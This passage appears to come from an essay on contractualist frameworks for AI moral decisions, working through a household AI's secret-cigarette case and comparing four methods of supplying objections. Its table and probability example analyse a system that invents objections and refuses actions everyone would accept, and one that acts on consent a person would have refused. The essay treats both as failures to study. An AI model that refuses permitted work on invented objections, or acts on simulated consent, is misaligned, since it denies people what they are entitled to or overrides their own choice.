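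In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin consider how well the approach captures the insights of philosophical contractualism, and suggest a modified version centred on impartial deliberation. That should help worker A if it means her weak bargaining position no longer counts against her. Both also helped write the alignment proposal, so this is more an internal revision than an outside criticism.

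### A secret cigarette

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) sets out a way for a machine to compare people's objections directly. In its example, a household AI system knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette and has to decide whether to tell the person it is talking to, perhaps the smoker's partner. The example uses just two values and gives each a number for how much it matters to each person in this case.

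| Value | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The system first discards any number below a threshold of 2, which removes the partner's privacy from consideration. It then checks which of the remaining values give someone a legitimate reason. The smoker has a privacy reason against disclosure, because the information is about the smoker, who hasn't agreed to share it. The partner has an autonomy reason for disclosure, because the partner could use the information to make better choices. The smoker's autonomy gives no reason either way, because the smoker wouldn't learn anything. The smoker's privacy has a value of 3 and the partner's autonomy has a value of 2, so the system keeps the secret.

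The number of people on each side makes no difference. If three flatmates each had an autonomy reason of strength 2 for being told, the smoker's reason of strength 3 would still win. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues chose to compare strengths because an earlier method accepted only arguments that succeeded from every person's point of view. That method might have reached no verdict when a car had to either hit a pedestrian or swerve and get scratched.

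The framework can fail to reach a verdict when the strongest reasons are equal. If the partner's autonomy also scored 3, each argument would defeat the other, and the system could accept neither. The same would happen if a rescuer could save either five strangers or one and everyone's reason to live had the same score. Rescue cases like this led Scanlon to revise his view, but the framework follows the older version.

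This framework comes closest to weighing reasons, because it checks whether an objection is legitimate before comparing its strength. But it measures strength only by how much someone cares. A smoker who exaggerated could defeat a better objection, and Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could manipulate the outcome. The framework can also dismiss an objection too easily. A worker who gave up her evening classes long ago may now score free evenings at 1, which is too low to meet the threshold, so the system would discard her objection before comparing it with anyone's. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues accept such results because they hold that people cannot reasonably reject a principle on grounds outside their own values. Scanlon would instead ask what anyone in her position has reason to want.

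Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect that in practice designers would usually set the numbers, or the system would infer them from context. The designers also choose the list of values. If trust isn't on it, the system can't take into account the partner's objection to being deceived, even if that objection would have scored 4 and reversed the decision. The cigarette case is an illustration, and they didn't test the framework on people.

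### Imagined and missing objections

Chloe's archive might contain letters about her divorce, which would give her an objection that the simulated Chloe never raised. Or the system might simulate her as intensely private when the real Chloe would gladly have let it search. All four methods can fail in similar ways.

| Method | Who supplies the objections | If it includes an objection nobody really has | If it misses a real objection |
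|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin training | Raters, in groups the developer chooses | A careless or dishonest group can change the outcome | People who rate nothing have no score to raise |
| Group-informed consensus | People who vote | A dishonest group can sink a good principle | A principle can pass because the people it burdens didn't vote |
| Simulated negotiation | A model of the people affected | The system refuses to do something that everyone would accept | The system acts on consent that the person would have refused |
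| Argumentation framework | Mostly the designers | An invented reason with a high score defeats every real one | A weaker reason wins |

Invented objections do especially serious harm when one objection is enough to defeat a rule. Suppose a system simulates 20 people's reactions to an acceptable rule, with an independent 5% chance of inventing a decisive objection for each person. The chance that it invents at least one, and so wrongly rejects the rule, is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Missing a real objection is also serious, because that objection could be the only one that should have defeated a rule. In a majority vote among 20 people, a single error of either kind would rarely change the result.

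Simulated objections are also easy to produce. A language model will usually produce one when asked, whereas a worker who complains risks losing hours. Suppose a model produces a serious-sounding objection to 95% of wrong rules and 80% of acceptable ones. An objection would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 and would raise the manager's probability that the one-day rule is wrong from 0.2 to just 0.23. If the model produced no serious objection when asked, that would be stronger evidence, and his probability should fall to about 0.06.

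Whether real models do better than this is an empirical question. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites Flechtner (2026) for the conclusion that language-model simulations still fall short of the standards for deliberation and representation on ethically contested questions. In a direct test, the workers would write down their objections before seeing the model's list. Researchers could then count how many of the workers' objections the model missed, and how many of the model's objections the workers said none of them held. They should pay particular attention to the strongest objections, because a model could predict 39 workers' objections perfectly and still be wrong about A's.

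The workers' answers wouldn't be a perfect standard for a contractualist, however. A model might identify a reason that a frightened or resigned worker has but doesn't mention, and on Scanlon's view that reason still counts. James thought that only actual demands create obligations, so on his view the unmentioned reason doesn't create one.

Even an accurate simulation isn't permission. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious man to save his life because nobody can ask him and he would almost certainly agree. The assistant can't ask Chloe either, but it would be searching her archive largely for other people's benefit, and she could reasonably want to decide that for herself. The case for relying on a prediction is weaker still when the person can be asked. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* describes predicting people's counterarguments as a "soft" version of Habermas's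 programme. Habermas favours the "hard" version, a real discussion with the people affected. A developer can do both. The software firm could ask a model what warehouse workers might object to, then show the workers the list and ask what is missing.
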